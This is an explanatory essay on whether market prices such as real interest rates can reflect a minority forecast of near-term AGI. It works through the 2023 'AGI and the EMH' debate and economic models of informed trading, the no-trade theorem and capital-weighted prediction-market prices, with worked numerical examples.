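# Who sets market prices when most investors reject a forecast, with AGI timelines as the test case

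## What it means for a price to contain a forecast

Investors buy bonds and shares to receive money later, so the price they will pay depends on what they expect to happen. Economists and forecasters use market prices as evidence of what investors expect about inflation, profits or growth. Prices are fairly easy to interpret this way when investors agree. When they disagree, the price depends on who trades, with how much money, how confidently and for how long, and economists have several rival accounts of how these factors combine. The test case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Much of the economics literature prefers the term transformative AI, for AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some investors expect AGI within a few years, and the dispute is over whether they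 could move prices toward their forecast when people who reject it hold most of the money.

### The exchange of January 2023

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published *AGI and the EMH* on the Effective Altruism Forum. EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices of traded assets reflect available information. The three argued that people who expected transformative AI would save less, because they would expect to be either far richer or dead, and that this would push up real interest rates. A real rate is the interest rate after inflation, so a loan at 5% in a year of 3% inflation earns the lender about 2% in real terms. But real rates were low. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year, and in autumn 2021 the UK had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of minus 2.4%.

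So either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit. Chow and colleagues leaned toward the first explanation because they doubted that skilled traders would leave billions of dollars unclaimed. They suggested that readers with short "timelines" (forecasts of when AGI will arrive) should probably lengthen them.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on the technical AGI safety team at DeepMind, argued that anyone who already knew that expecting AGI within 30 years was a contrarian view should not change their mind on learning that bond prices did not reflect it. Most people, including the wealthiest and most influential, do not expect AGI that soon, he wrote, so market prices do not reflect that expectation. He was comfortable disagreeing with them because the arguments for AGI seemed solid to him, and he thought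 the people working on the question had considered it far more seriously than everyone else.

Another commenter objected that prices often reflect facts known to very few, and cited the share prices of lithium producers, which jumped in 1954 after the first hydrogen bomb tests although most people did not know the bomb used lithium. Halperin, now an assistant professor of economics at the University of Virginia, agreed emphatically, writing in a reply that appears in *All of basil.halperin's Comments + Replies* that market prices are "not a democracy". The most knowledgeable traders have the most to gain from trading, so they trade and determine the price regardless of consensus.

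Shah then asked Halperin to describe, concretely, a world in which AGI within 30 years is a very contrarian view even among hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires, but market prices still point to it. It seemed to Shah that the unconvinced would take the other side of every trade the believers made, and win because they have more money. Halperin's last comment in the exchange was gracious about Shah's writing but did not describe such a world.

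How strongly a price counts as evidence depends on who sets it. If Shah is right, someone who already knows that most wealthy investors reject near-term AGI learns nothing more from low real rates, and treating them as fresh evidence would count the same opinion twice. If Halperin is right, low rates reflect the judgment of the few people who looked hardest with money at risk, and someone who believes in near-term AGI should become less sure. Halperin's reply fits a little awkwardly with his own post with Chow and colleagues, where a passage on inequality describes asset prices, "crudely", as a wealth-weighted average across investors. That sounds more like Shah's view, but the passage is about whose saving sets the interest rate rather than whose forecast is correct, so it is not quite a concession.

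### How buying and selling make a price

An asset is anything a person can own for the money it will bring later, such as a bond, a share or a building. Its price clears the market when the amount people want to buy at that price equals the amount people want to sell. Suppose that at $50 investors want to buy 1,200 shares of a company while owners want to sell only 800. Buyers who can't get shares offer more. As the price rises, owners want to sell more shares and investors want to buy fewer, until at $55 both sides want to trade 1,000. The marginal buyer is the investor who, at $55, is indifferent between buying and selling. Everyone who wants to trade at $55 can do so, even if nobody believes that price is correct.

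A price contains a forecast to the extent that a different expectation would have changed the orders that set it. The simplest case is a contract that pays $1 if AGI exists by the end of 2030 and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 20 cents, the price implies a 20% chance of AGI by then, leaving aside interest and the reward buyers want for bearing risk.

Forecasts are harder to infer from bond prices. A bond that will pay $100 of today's purchasing power in ten years costs about $85 at a real interest rate of 1.6%, and about $64 at 4.6%. Investors who expect rates to rise therefore sell, which lowers the price and raises the rate. But many things other than AI move real rates, and the same rate can fit different beliefs. One commenter on *AGI and the EMH* pointed out that low rates are compatible with investors who think growth could be either very fast or very slow. Such investors may still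 want safe bonds, because an extra dollar matters most to them if they turn out poor.

Shares raise a different difficulty. A share price reflects the profits of one company, so an investor can accept the forecast and still decline to buy the shares. Another commenter described spending an hour trying to convince a friend in private equity that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was cheap at $30 billion. The friend did not directly dispute the arguments for short timelines, but he doubted that OpenAI would be the company to earn the profits, with Google, Meta and Anthropic close behind.

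Economists call the general version of this the joint hypothesis problem, which Chow and colleagues credit to Eugene Fama's 1970 work. Calling a price wrong requires a theory of the right price. Comparing the actual price with the theoretical one tests the market and the theory together, so a mismatch does not show which failed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI and a critic in the thread, explained that prices anticipate events because foresighted traders buy early, expecting to profit later when the fact is plain and everyone else agrees. On this account, a price contains a forecast of what other investors will come to believe. For a company's earnings, that is almost the same as a forecast of the earnings. The two can differ for an event that few people accept until it has happened, or that leaves nobody alive to collect the profits.

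The EMH itself comes in three strengths, which Fama set out in the same 1970 review:

- The weak form claims only that prices reflect past prices, so that nobody can profit reliably by studying charts.
- The semi-strong form adds all public information, from company accounts to scientific papers.
- The strong form adds private information as well, including what insiders know.

Chow and colleagues define the EMH loosely in the semi-strong sense, as the claim that a price incorporates all public information about an asset. The lithium story, if it holds up, supports a stronger version, since the government had released nothing about lithium. The semi-strong form is the one that matters for AGI. Believers in the forecast rely mostly on papers, test results and the laboratories' own announcements, all of which a bond trader can read, and they claim to analyze these public facts better. Price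 efficiency is a matter of degree. The more of the available information a price already contains, the harder it is to earn a reliable excess return by trading on that information.

An informed trader has better information or analysis about an asset's value than the price reflects. A noise trader buys and sells for reasons unrelated to that value, such as needing cash for a house or following a fashion. Both move prices, and the change that a trade of a given size causes is its price impact. An observer can't tell from the price alone which kind of trader caused the change.

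An informed trader who thinks an asset is too cheap can buy it, but one who thinks it is too expensive and doesn't own any has to sell it short. This means borrowing the asset, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less. A trader who shorts a share at $50 and buys it back at $40 keeps $10, minus the lender's fee. But if the share rises to $80, he loses $30 plus the fee, and there is no limit to how much he can lose.

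Traders with strong views and little money can invest with borrowed money, which is called leverage. Someone who puts $100 of her own and $200 of a bank's into shares gains 30% on her own money if the shares rise 10%, and loses 30% if they fall 10%. After a loss, the lender may demand more collateral, which is called a margin call. If she cannot meet it, she has to sell, even if she is right about where the price will end up.

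### Four meanings of "majority"

Shah and Halperin disagree partly because "most people" can refer to at least four groups. The table shows how many people accept a given forecast in an invented country of 1,000 adults, 100 of whom invest.

| Group | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 950 |
| Investors | 40 | 60 |
| Capital those investors own | $70 million | $30 million |
| Capital that actively trades | $5 million | $20 million |

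Most investors reject the forecast, but the 40 who accept it are richer and own most of the capital. They keep nearly all of their money in holdings they never adjust, so most of the money that moves in response to opinion belongs to investors who reject the forecast.

The gap between the last two rows is large in real bond markets. Several commenters on *AGI and the EMH* noted that banks hold government bonds to meet capital requirements and that pension funds hold them to match future payments. A pension fund manager who privately expects AGI in 2035 cannot realistically tell the regulator that payments after that date no longer matter, so her fund keeps its billions in bonds. She might change her personal savings, but that would have little effect on the price.

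Halperin's remark about democracy is a good answer to a claim about all adults, as the lithium case illustrates, but a weaker one to Shah, who had already included the wealthy and had conceded in his first comment that investors might in principle know something the public does not. Shah's follow-up question was about capital. Below, a minority forecast means one that investors holding most of the capital reject. Whether the price can still reflect such a forecast depends a good deal on the active money in the last row.

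### Who expects AGI soon

Whether near-term AGI is a minority forecast depends on whom one asks. Chow and colleagues used widely differing forecasts in their January 2023 model of interest rates. The yearly probabilities they took from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published a detailed forecast of AI timelines, imply a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The median forecast of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, was 20% by the same year. Both forecasts came from people who took the idea seriously, yet put the chance within twenty years below 50%.

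Neither figure is weighted by money. Prices depend on what investors think, and the evidence about that is mostly testimony. A trader of global interest rates at a large hedge fund commented on *AGI and the EMH* that "no one in rates markets" talked about AI driving a massive increase in growth. Carl Shulman, another participant, reported almost no discussion of AGI among financial analysts and consultants, and guessed that less than $1 trillion of capital was invested on the view that AGI would come by the 2030s. A later commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* had looked at every analyst report they could find and concluded that the market was not pricing in AGI. These are individual impressions, and the first two are from 2023, before most of the progress that moved other people's timelines.

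Chow and his coauthors replied that plenty of investors were thinking about near-term AGI. They named the asset manager Cathie Wood, who expected AGI in 6 to 12 years and growth of 30% to 50% a year to follow, and Masayoshi Son, who raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the thesis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. Wood is a fair example. Son is a weaker one, because he raised the fund in 2017, thirty years before his predicted date, and it is unclear how many of his investors shared his reasons. Still, both show that the idea had reached people with a great deal of capital. It seems likely that investors who expect near-term AGI still hold a minority of capital, but the evidence supports less confidence than Shah had in 2023, and there is no count of investors' opinions to settle the question.

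### Four accounts of how disagreement becomes a price

Halperin argues that informed traders set the price, because they keep buying or selling until it matches their estimate. They can do this only if they have enough money and confidence to continue while everyone else trades against them.

Shah's question suggests a different account, in which the price is an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by the capital behind each. Similarly, Shulman argued that even $1 trillion of believers' money could buy only a small fraction of the semiconductor, cloud and AI companies at current prices. On this account, how far the price moves depends on how much capital each side will commit.

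In another account, a few investors have much more influence than their wealth would suggest. If optimists can borrow heavily and skeptics cannot easily sell short, the optimists can set the price almost alone. The outcome depends mainly on who can borrow and how much it costs to bet the other way.

The remaining account concerns the limits of arbitrage, the risks and costs that keep investors who see a wrong price from correcting it. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the original post, applies a version of this account to AGI. It argues that a bet on short timelines ties up investors' capital until they are either dead or too rich to care about the money, so savvy investors decline the bet and interest rates stay low. On this account, a correct minority's effect on the price depends on whether it can hold its position until other investors agree, and whether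 it would still have a use for the winnings.

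## The case that informed traders set the price

Halperin's view is that informed traders set the price because they have more reason to trade than other investors do. Suppose a share costs $100 and one trader knows it is worth $130. She gains $30 on every share she buys, so she keeps buying. The people selling to her have no comparable reason to keep selling at $100. Most of them have never studied the company, and when they notice steady buying, they may suspect the buyer knows something and ask for a higher price.

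An informed trader's buy orders raise the price in two ways. They use up the shares on offer, and they lead other people to revise their estimates. If her orders only used up shares, she would need enough money to outlast everyone who disagreed with her. Because other people also revise their estimates, she may need very little money, and it doesn't matter how many people started out with the wrong estimate.

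### Kyle's model of one informed trader

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how far the price moves when others learn from orders. His model has an insider, who knows what the share will be worth, and noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Dealers take the other side of all these orders, but they see only the total and cannot tell which part came from the insider. Because the dealers compete, they set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that total.

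Suppose that before trading, everyone expects the share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $20, so the true value falls between $80 and $120 about two times in three. The noise traders' combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The insider learns that the true value is $130.

Kyle proved that the insider's best order is proportional to the gap between the true value and the expected one. The multiplier, β, is the standard deviation of the noise orders divided by that of the value, or 1,000 / 20 = 50. The gap here is $30, so she buys 50 × 30 = 1,500 shares. The dealers raise the price by λ = 1/(2β) = $0.01 for each share of net buying. If the noise orders cancel out, the price rises to 100 + 0.01 × 1,500 = $115, halfway to the true value.

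The dealers stop at $115 because they can't be sure why people are buying. The insider's orders vary with the value she learns, and their standard deviation is 50 × 20 = 1,000 shares, the same as the noise. Dealers who see net buying of 1,500 shares therefore attribute half of it, 750 shares, to her. She would order 750 shares if she had learned that the value was $115.

The insider stops at 1,500 shares because each extra share raises the price of all the others:

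| Shares she buys | Price | Profit per share | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $105 | $25 | $12,500 |
| 1,000 | $110 | $20 | $20,000 |
| 1,500 | $115 | $15 | $22,500 |
| 2,000 | $120 | $10 | $20,000 |
| 3,000 | $130 | $0 | $0 |

Without the noise traders, the dealers could work out the value from the informed trader's order and would charge her $130. But more noise doesn't make the price less accurate on average. If the noise orders double in size, she can hide a larger order among them, so she buys 3,000 shares and the price still goes to $115.

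With many rounds of trading, she spreads her purchases out and the price approaches $130 by the end. She trades much less than the noise traders, yet Kyle concludes that she "ultimately determines what price is established at the end of trading". Random orders tend to cancel out over time, while hers keep pushing the price up.

These formulas don't include the number of people who were wrong about the value, or their wealth. This is the strongest support for Halperin. But the formulas also leave out the insider's wealth, because Kyle assumes that she can pay for any order and doesn't mind risk.

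### Why research keeps prices from being fully efficient

Kyle's insider gets her information for free, but real investors pay for analysts, data and time. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) showed that this cost prevents prices from reflecting everything research could uncover. If they did, anyone could learn the results from the price, and nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did any research, the first trader to do some would make an easy profit. The market settles between these extremes, where the profit from research just covers its cost.

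In their model, part of an asset's return is visible to anyone who pays for research, and nobody can foresee the rest. Traders who don't pay try to infer the findings from the price. They succeed only in part, because the supply of the asset also varies at random. The share of the findings that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where c is the cost of research, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the foreseeable part of the return divided by that of the unforeseeable part. Suppose the two parts vary equally, so that n is 1, and a is 0.001 per dollar. If research costs $100, the price reveals about 78% of what it uncovers. At $200, the price reveals about 51%. As in Kyle's model, the amount of noise drops out, because extra noise makes research more profitable and more traders pay for it.

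Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted "to redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it", and their result partly supports Halperin on AGI. Reading the public evidence on AI timelines costs very little compared with the sums invested in government bonds, so bond prices should reflect most of what a careful reader would learn. However, traders who skip the research can interpret the price only because they have seen how earlier prices related to outcomes. AGI would arrive only once, so bond traders have no such record for it.

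### How a price can move with little trading

Informed traders may not need to trade heavily to set a price. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions they would not trade at all. They begin with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. By then, everyone has made the trades they wanted for ordinary reasons, such as insuring against a bad harvest. If the trader now offers to buy, the others can infer that he has good news, so nobody will sell to him at the old price.

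The paper includes a numerical example, which is easier to follow as a bet on the harvest. Ann wins a dollar from Ben if the harvest is good, and pays him a dollar if it is bad. One of five crop reports is true:

| Report | Probability of this report and a good harvest | Probability of this report and a bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
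| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann can tell only whether the report is "1 or 2", "3 or 4" or 5, and Ben only whether it is 1, "2 or 3" or "4 or 5". The report is actually 3, so Ann sees "3 or 4" and puts the chance of a good harvest at 0.20 out of 0.30, or two thirds. Ben sees "2 or 3" and puts the chance of a bad harvest at two thirds. If they think no further, both accept the bet.

Now suppose each also asks when the other would accept. Ann would refuse if she saw report 5, because a bad harvest would be four times as likely as a good one. So if Ben saw "4 or 5" and Ann accepted, he would know that the report was 4, which favors her, and should refuse. Ann, who has seen "3 or 4", can work out that Ben would refuse if the report were 4. The bet can therefore go ahead only on report 3, when the chances are even, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline it. A footnote credits Milton Harris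 with calling this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would have him as a member.

The price changes even though nobody trades. Suppose the $1 contract on AGI by the end of 2030 is priced at 20 cents, and the traders' combined private information is twice as likely to turn up if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The odds go from 20:80 to 40:80, and the price rises to 33 cents. Milgrom and Stokey showed that the size of this change doesn't depend on the traders' wealth or original opinions about AGI. They also rejected the idea that one person can profit from private information without affecting the price, writing that a trader with new information is never "small".

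*More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, objects that the theorem assumes every trader can already calculate the new price, so it doesn't explain how prices form. That seems right, because the theorem shows that nobody would want to trade at 33 cents but doesn't explain who first quotes that price. Taken literally, the theorem also removes the incentive that Halperin relies on, because a trader who can't profit from knowledge has no reason to acquire it. Noise traders restore the incentive by trading for reasons of their own.

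The theorem has another condition, which matters more for AGI. Traders' beliefs must be "concordant", which roughly means that traders can start with different views on whether AGI is near but must agree on how far a given piece of evidence should move them.

### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

A commenter raised the lithium case against Shah. It comes from Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. Alchian and his colleagues wanted to know what fuel the new hydrogen bomb used, but Herman Kahn, who also worked at RAND, refused to tell them. So Alchian looked up which companies produced each candidate metal and asked a broker for their share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America's had soared. Alchian circulated a memo, and the head of RAND told him to suppress it.

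Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the lost study from newspaper records. Lithium Corporation's shares jumped around Castle Bravo, the first American test of lithium fuel, on March 1, 1954. The commenter had placed the jump after the first hydrogen bomb tests, but the first test, in November 1952, used liquid deuterium. The shares closed 1953 at $5.125 and had reached $8.875 by the last trading day before Castle Bravo, a rise of 73% in two months. Three weeks after the test they reached $13.125, up another 48%. They ended 1954 at $28.75, a return of 461% for the year, while producers of beryllium, thallium and thorium returned between 61% and 64%.

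Alchian remembered the price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, which is a larger and earlier rise than the real one. But his conclusion holds up, because anyone who compared these companies in the spring of 1954 would have picked lithium.

Whether the price reflected secret information is less clear. *Popular Science* had suggested in 1952 that lithium might become "the H Bomb metal", so investors could have been acting on a published guess. The Atomic Energy Commission had agreed in 1951 to begin producing lithium fuel, and suppliers may have noticed the government's interest. Newhard takes the rise before the test as a sign of inside information, which is plausible, though the paper doesn't identify anyone who traded on it.

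The price movement over the rest of the year fits poorly with a strong version of Halperin's view. Someone who bought on March 23, after the sharp rise and the *New York Times* report of a record hydrogen blast, would still have more than doubled their money by the end of December. Newhard's explanation is that information about lithium came out slowly and its usefulness remained uncertain. That may be right, but one would also expect the price to take ten months to rise if informed traders had only limited influence.

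### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, while the New York Stock Exchange was open. Four main contractors could have been responsible, according to Sutter's *The space shuttle and the stock market*. Rockwell International made the shuttle and its engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel boosters. An official panel took several months to trace the failure to a component made by Morton Thiokol. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) found that trading in the four companies' shares "seemingly singled out" Morton Thiokol immediately after the crash.

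The word "seemingly" is important because, if Morton Thiokol depended more on the shuttle than the other companies did, its shares should have fallen more even if investors had no idea which part had failed. Information Transfer Economics' *efficient markets and challenger* (2016) raises this possibility and puts Thiokol's shuttle revenue at about twice that of the others. James Surowiecki, who had told the story in a book, granted in a comment on Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005) that greater dependence on the shuttle might explain part of Thiokol's larger fall. He added that Thiokol was a small conglomerate that also made airbags, salt and chemicals.

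A separate study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, found that the damage spread only to contractors that earned more than 5% of their revenue from NASA. It also reports that within days the market had identified Morton Thiokol as the company most likely to be affected. This is decent evidence that investors can quickly work out who stands to lose, but weaker evidence that they knew which part had failed, since the company most affected is not necessarily the one at fault.

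### When others doubt that the buyer knows anything

In the lithium and Challenger cases, some people were in a position to know a physical fact that others could expect to learn before long. Nobody knows the date of AGI in that way. Believers rely mostly on public evidence, which other investors can read and disagree with.

The dealers in Kyle's model raise the price only because they know that an insider is trading. Suppose instead they think there is a one in ten chance that the buyer knows the value, and that otherwise she is a mistaken enthusiast who would place the same order. Net buying of 1,500 shares then raises their estimate by a tenth as much, so the price goes to $101.50 instead of $115.

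She could respond by buying more. If the dealers keep adding only a tenth of a cent per share, her most profitable order is 15,000 shares, which takes the price to $115. But that order costs about $1.7 million, compared with about $170,000 for the original. The less other people trust her judgment, the more her influence depends on her wealth, and the closer Halperin's account comes to Shah's.

The no-trade theorem has the same problem. A striking result on an AI test might double one investor's odds of AGI by 2030 and leave another's unchanged. Their beliefs are then not concordant, and each may bet against the other, taking the other's willingness to bet as a sign of poor judgment. Such disagreement can last for years, and the price then depends on how the two sides' money combines.

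Halperin's side can reasonably reply that orders usually arrive without an explanation. Dealers who see heavy selling of long-term government bonds can't tell whether it comes from an AGI believer or from a fund with better information about inflation, so they will lower the price in either case. The price may recover, though, if other investors look for a reason, find nothing they regard as news, and buy the bonds. Employees of AI laboratories fit the informed trader in Kyle's model better than most believers do, because they can see unpublished results. But they would need to know something that changes the AGI forecast, not just which product comes next.

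### Whether traders have thought about AGI at all

Shah assumed that most investors had considered near-term AGI and rejected it. Another commenter on *AGI and the EMH* doubted that traders had a view at all. The commenter argued that share prices predict companies' success fairly well because many people study products, customers and managers, and those who do it well receive more money to invest, but that nobody was doing the same for AGI and interest rates. In the commenter's view, trading firms' internal messages would contain no estimate of the probability of transformative AI, not even a low one, and the occasional trader who had an estimate would control too little money to affect interest rates.

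If that is correct, low interest rates in 2023 were not even weak evidence against near-term AGI, because prices can't reflect a judgment that nobody made.

The natural reply is that large unclaimed profits would lead investors to study the question. Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were wrong about AGI, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US Treasury bonds alone. A fund that captured a thousandth of that would make $1 billion, enough to pay a team of analysts for decades. Only a few funds would need to look into it, since on Halperin's account the rest of the market would learn from their trades. One participant argued that the lack of analysis could itself be a sign that there was nothing to exploit. Another answered that firms that had examined the question and given up would have left a record, and that the objection was not about such firms.

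The reply about profits is strong against the idea that research was too expensive, but weaker against the idea that traders never considered the question. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders know what kinds of things research might uncover before they decide whether to pay for it. To a fund manager who has never taken AGI seriously, the chance to make $1 trillion looks like one of the many odd theories about bonds that she hears each year. Her investors will probably judge her results long before anyone can test the theory.

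The objection is also about how much attention investors were paying to AGI in January 2023, and that can change quickly. Analysts now spend a lot of time on AI companies, so it is harder to believe that almost no investors have considered AGI. But an analyst can forecast chip sales for the next three years without considering how AGI would affect a 30-year bond.

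## The case that prices average opinions by capital

Shulman accepted that well-informed traders have the most to gain from trading, but he doubted that those who expected AGI had enough money to set prices. He thought buying semiconductor, cloud and AI companies was a much better use of their capital than betting on interest rates. But if investors with $1 trillion came to expect AGI soon, they could afford only a small part of those industries at current prices. As their buying raised prices, a larger group of investors who didn't expect AGI would sell to them, and prices would stop rising well short of the level the believers thought right.

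A reply from Halperin's side objected that by this argument nothing could ever move a price, and that prices can move without much trading, as in the no-trade theorem. Shulman answered that a price can jump without trading only if nobody wants to trade against it at the new level. Skeptics would sell shares in AI companies priced at very high multiples of earnings. He compared this to the betting markets on the 2020 US presidential election, where he and many others made money by betting that Donald Trump would not overturn the result. Informed bettors had plenty of incentive to correct the odds, but for a while partisans' bets far outweighed theirs.

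In Shulman's argument, the two groups keep their own opinions and the price settles where their orders balance. Chow and colleagues similarly gave a rough description of asset prices as a wealth-weighted average of opinions, which is exactly right under certain assumptions.

### Deriving the average

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) assumes that every trader follows the Kelly rule, which tells a gambler how much to stake so that her wealth grows as fast as possible over many bets. Following the rule is the same as having logarithmic utility, which means valuing every doubling of wealth equally, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 is as good as going from $2,000 to $4,000. Losing everything is infinitely bad, so a trader betting on a contract that pays $1 if AGI exists by the end of 2030 always holds some money back unless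 she is certain of the outcome.

If she puts the probability of AGI at p and the contract costs m, the rule tells her to stake this fraction of her wealth on AGI:

(p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is below m, she bets against AGI instead and stakes (m − p) / m. In both cases, the number of contracts she buys is

wealth × (p − m) / (m(1 − m))

where a negative number means that she sells. Every contract that one trader buys, another has to sell, so these numbers must add up to zero across the market. Since m(1 − m) is the same for everyone, it drops out, and the price is

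m = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where each w is one trader's wealth. This is the capital-weighted average of their beliefs.

Suppose that 10% of investors put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 60% and the other 90% put it at 5%. A poll that counted every investor equally would average 10.5%. The price would be 7.75% if the believers held 5% of the capital, 21.5% if they held 30%, and 38% if they held 60%.

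Suppose investors have $1,000 in total and the believers hold $300 of it. The trades balance at a price of 21.5 cents. The believers stake 49% of their money, or $147, to buy 684 contracts, and the skeptics stake 77% of theirs, or $537, on the other side of those contracts. Nobody in this market thinks the probability is 21.5%. Each side still finds the bet attractive at that price but doesn't want to risk more of its wealth.

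The formula depends only on what people believe and how much money they have, so a careful forecast and a guess have the same effect if the same amount of money is behind them. Someone who already knew everyone's beliefs and wealth could calculate the price and would learn nothing from seeing it, which was Shah's point about interest rates.

### What happens when skeptics doubt themselves

Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation assumes traders "do not reason further about what the price might reveal", unlike the dealers in Kyle's model.

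They also examine traders who stake only a fraction λ of what the Kelly rule recommends. Such a trader behaves exactly like one who follows the rule in full but believes λp + (1 − λ)m, a mixture of her own estimate p and the market's estimate m, so λ can be treated as her confidence in her own judgment. The price is still a weighted average, but each trader's weight is now her wealth multiplied by her confidence.

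Suppose the believers hold 5% of the capital and trust their estimate completely. The skeptics hold 95% but suspect that other traders know more about AI than they do, so they stake only a fiftieth of the recommended amount. Their weight falls from 0.95 to 0.019, which is less than the believers' 0.05, and the price rises from 7.75% to about 45%.

A world like this would be a fair answer to Shah's question to Halperin. Most wealthy investors in it think AGI is unlikely but don't trust that opinion enough to bet much money on it. Shulman expected skeptics to be much more willing to bet than that. It is hard to say whether he is right in general, because professional investors are used to judging whether shares are overpriced, but few have experience judging when AGI will arrive.

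### Traders who stake their whole budget

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) gets a different result by assuming that traders have a fixed budget and care only about expected profit. Such a trader bets her whole budget on AGI if she thinks its probability is even slightly above the price, and all of it against AGI if she thinks the probability is slightly below.

If the believers put $300 on AGI and the skeptics put $700 against it, the $1,000 total covers 1,000 contracts that pay $1 each. The believers have paid $300 for their 1,000 contracts, so the price is 30 cents. More generally, the price settles at the share of the money held by people whose estimate is above it. Manski notes that Ali derived the same condition in 1977 for betting pools at racetracks.

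In this market, the strength of people's beliefs hardly matters. Believers with 30% of the capital produce a price of 30 cents, whether they think the probability of AGI is 60% or 99%. This makes it difficult to infer traders' beliefs from the price. Manski proved that at a price of m, the average belief, weighted by budget, can be anywhere between m² and 2m − m², so a price of 20 cents is consistent with an average belief between 4% and 36%.

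Learning from the price doesn't necessarily help either. A skeptic who sees a price of 30 cents and raises his estimate from 5% to 25% still bets all his money against AGI. The price would change only if his estimate rose above 30% and he switched sides.

Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, compare the two kinds of market using five traders who have equal amounts of money and put the probability of an event at 90%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 30%. If they all stake everything, the price is 40 cents. If they follow the Kelly rule, it is 52 cents, because the trader at 90% bets much more than the three who are mildly doubtful. The paper also proves that when traders with equal budgets stake everything, the price is above 50 cents exactly when most of them think the event is more likely than not. This kind of market therefore works like a majority vote, weighted by money if budgets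 differ, which makes it an exception to Halperin's claim that market prices are not a democracy.

### How much the price depends on caution

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to an earlier version of Manski's paper. They showed that when traders have logarithmic utility, the price equals the average of their beliefs weighted by capital, and they argued that Manski's special case was "in fact a worst-case scenario". They also calculated prices for traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread over ten percentage points, the price was usually within one point of the average belief, although the gaps were larger for Manski's traders.

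They also had data on beliefs from an online contest in which about 1,320 players per game estimated the probability that each American football team would win. Prices for the same games on a real-money betting exchange were close to the players' average estimate. Where the two differed, the prices were more extreme, as one would expect if traders were more cautious than the Kelly rule requires. This evidence is only indirect, because the contest players were probably not the people who set the exchange's prices.

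AGI is a harder case than football. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are a less reliable guide to average beliefs when they are close to $0 or $1, or when beliefs are very spread out, especially if they fall into two clusters. The AGI example has two clusters 55 percentage points apart. The table gives the price for traders who stake everything, traders who follow the Kelly rule, and traders who are three times as risk-averse as the Kelly rule implies, using Wolfers and Zitzewitz's formula for how much such traders buy.

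| Believers' share of capital | Stake everything | Kelly rule | Three times as risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7.75% | 6.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 38% | 31.8% |

Very cautious traders bet heavily only when they feel nearly certain. A skeptic who gives the forecast a 5% chance is much closer to certainty than a believer who gives it 60%, so caution on both sides gives the skeptics more influence and lowers the price.

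The exact capital-weighted average is therefore a special case, and applying it to real prices could give an error of several percentage points. However, the price rises with the believers' share of capital in every column, which is enough for Shulman's argument. Manski reached a similar position in a postscript, where he accepted the result for logarithmic utility and concluded that prices depend on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together.

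Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring". The post argued that supporters of prediction markets had claimed only that prices were good predictors, not that they equaled the average belief. This is a reasonable defense of markets on elections or football, because anyone can compare thousands of past prices with the results. Nobody can check prices for AGI this way, so how much to trust them depends more on whose beliefs they reflect.

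### Why uncertain investors count for less

A share has no fixed payout, so investors have to estimate both what it is worth and how wrong they might be. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth v on average, with a standard deviation of s, and the price is P. If she buys x shares, her expected gain is x(v − P), but the variance of her result is x²s², so buying twice as many shares quadruples it. A common assumption in finance is that she maximizes

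x(v − P) − x²s² / (2t)

where t is her risk tolerance, a measure of how much risk she will accept for a given expected gain. The best number of shares is then

x = (t / s²) × (v − P)

An investor's order is the gap between her estimate and the price, multiplied by her risk tolerance t and divided by the variance s². Suppose first that there is no net supply, meaning that for every share one investor holds, another has sold one short. The orders then add up to zero, and the price is the average of everyone's estimates, weighted by each investor's t / s².

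Suppose skeptics with a total weight of 90 think an AI company's shares are worth $100, while believers with a total weight of 10 think they are worth $300. The price is (90 × 100 + 10 × 300) / 100 = $120. At that price the skeptics sell 90 × 20 = 1,800 shares and the believers buy 10 × 180 = 1,800.

Suppose the believers still think the shares are worth $300 but become less sure, and their standard deviation doubles. Their variance quadruples and their weight falls from 10 to 2.5. The price drops to (9,000 + 750) / 92.5, or about $105.40, although nobody's estimate or wealth has changed.

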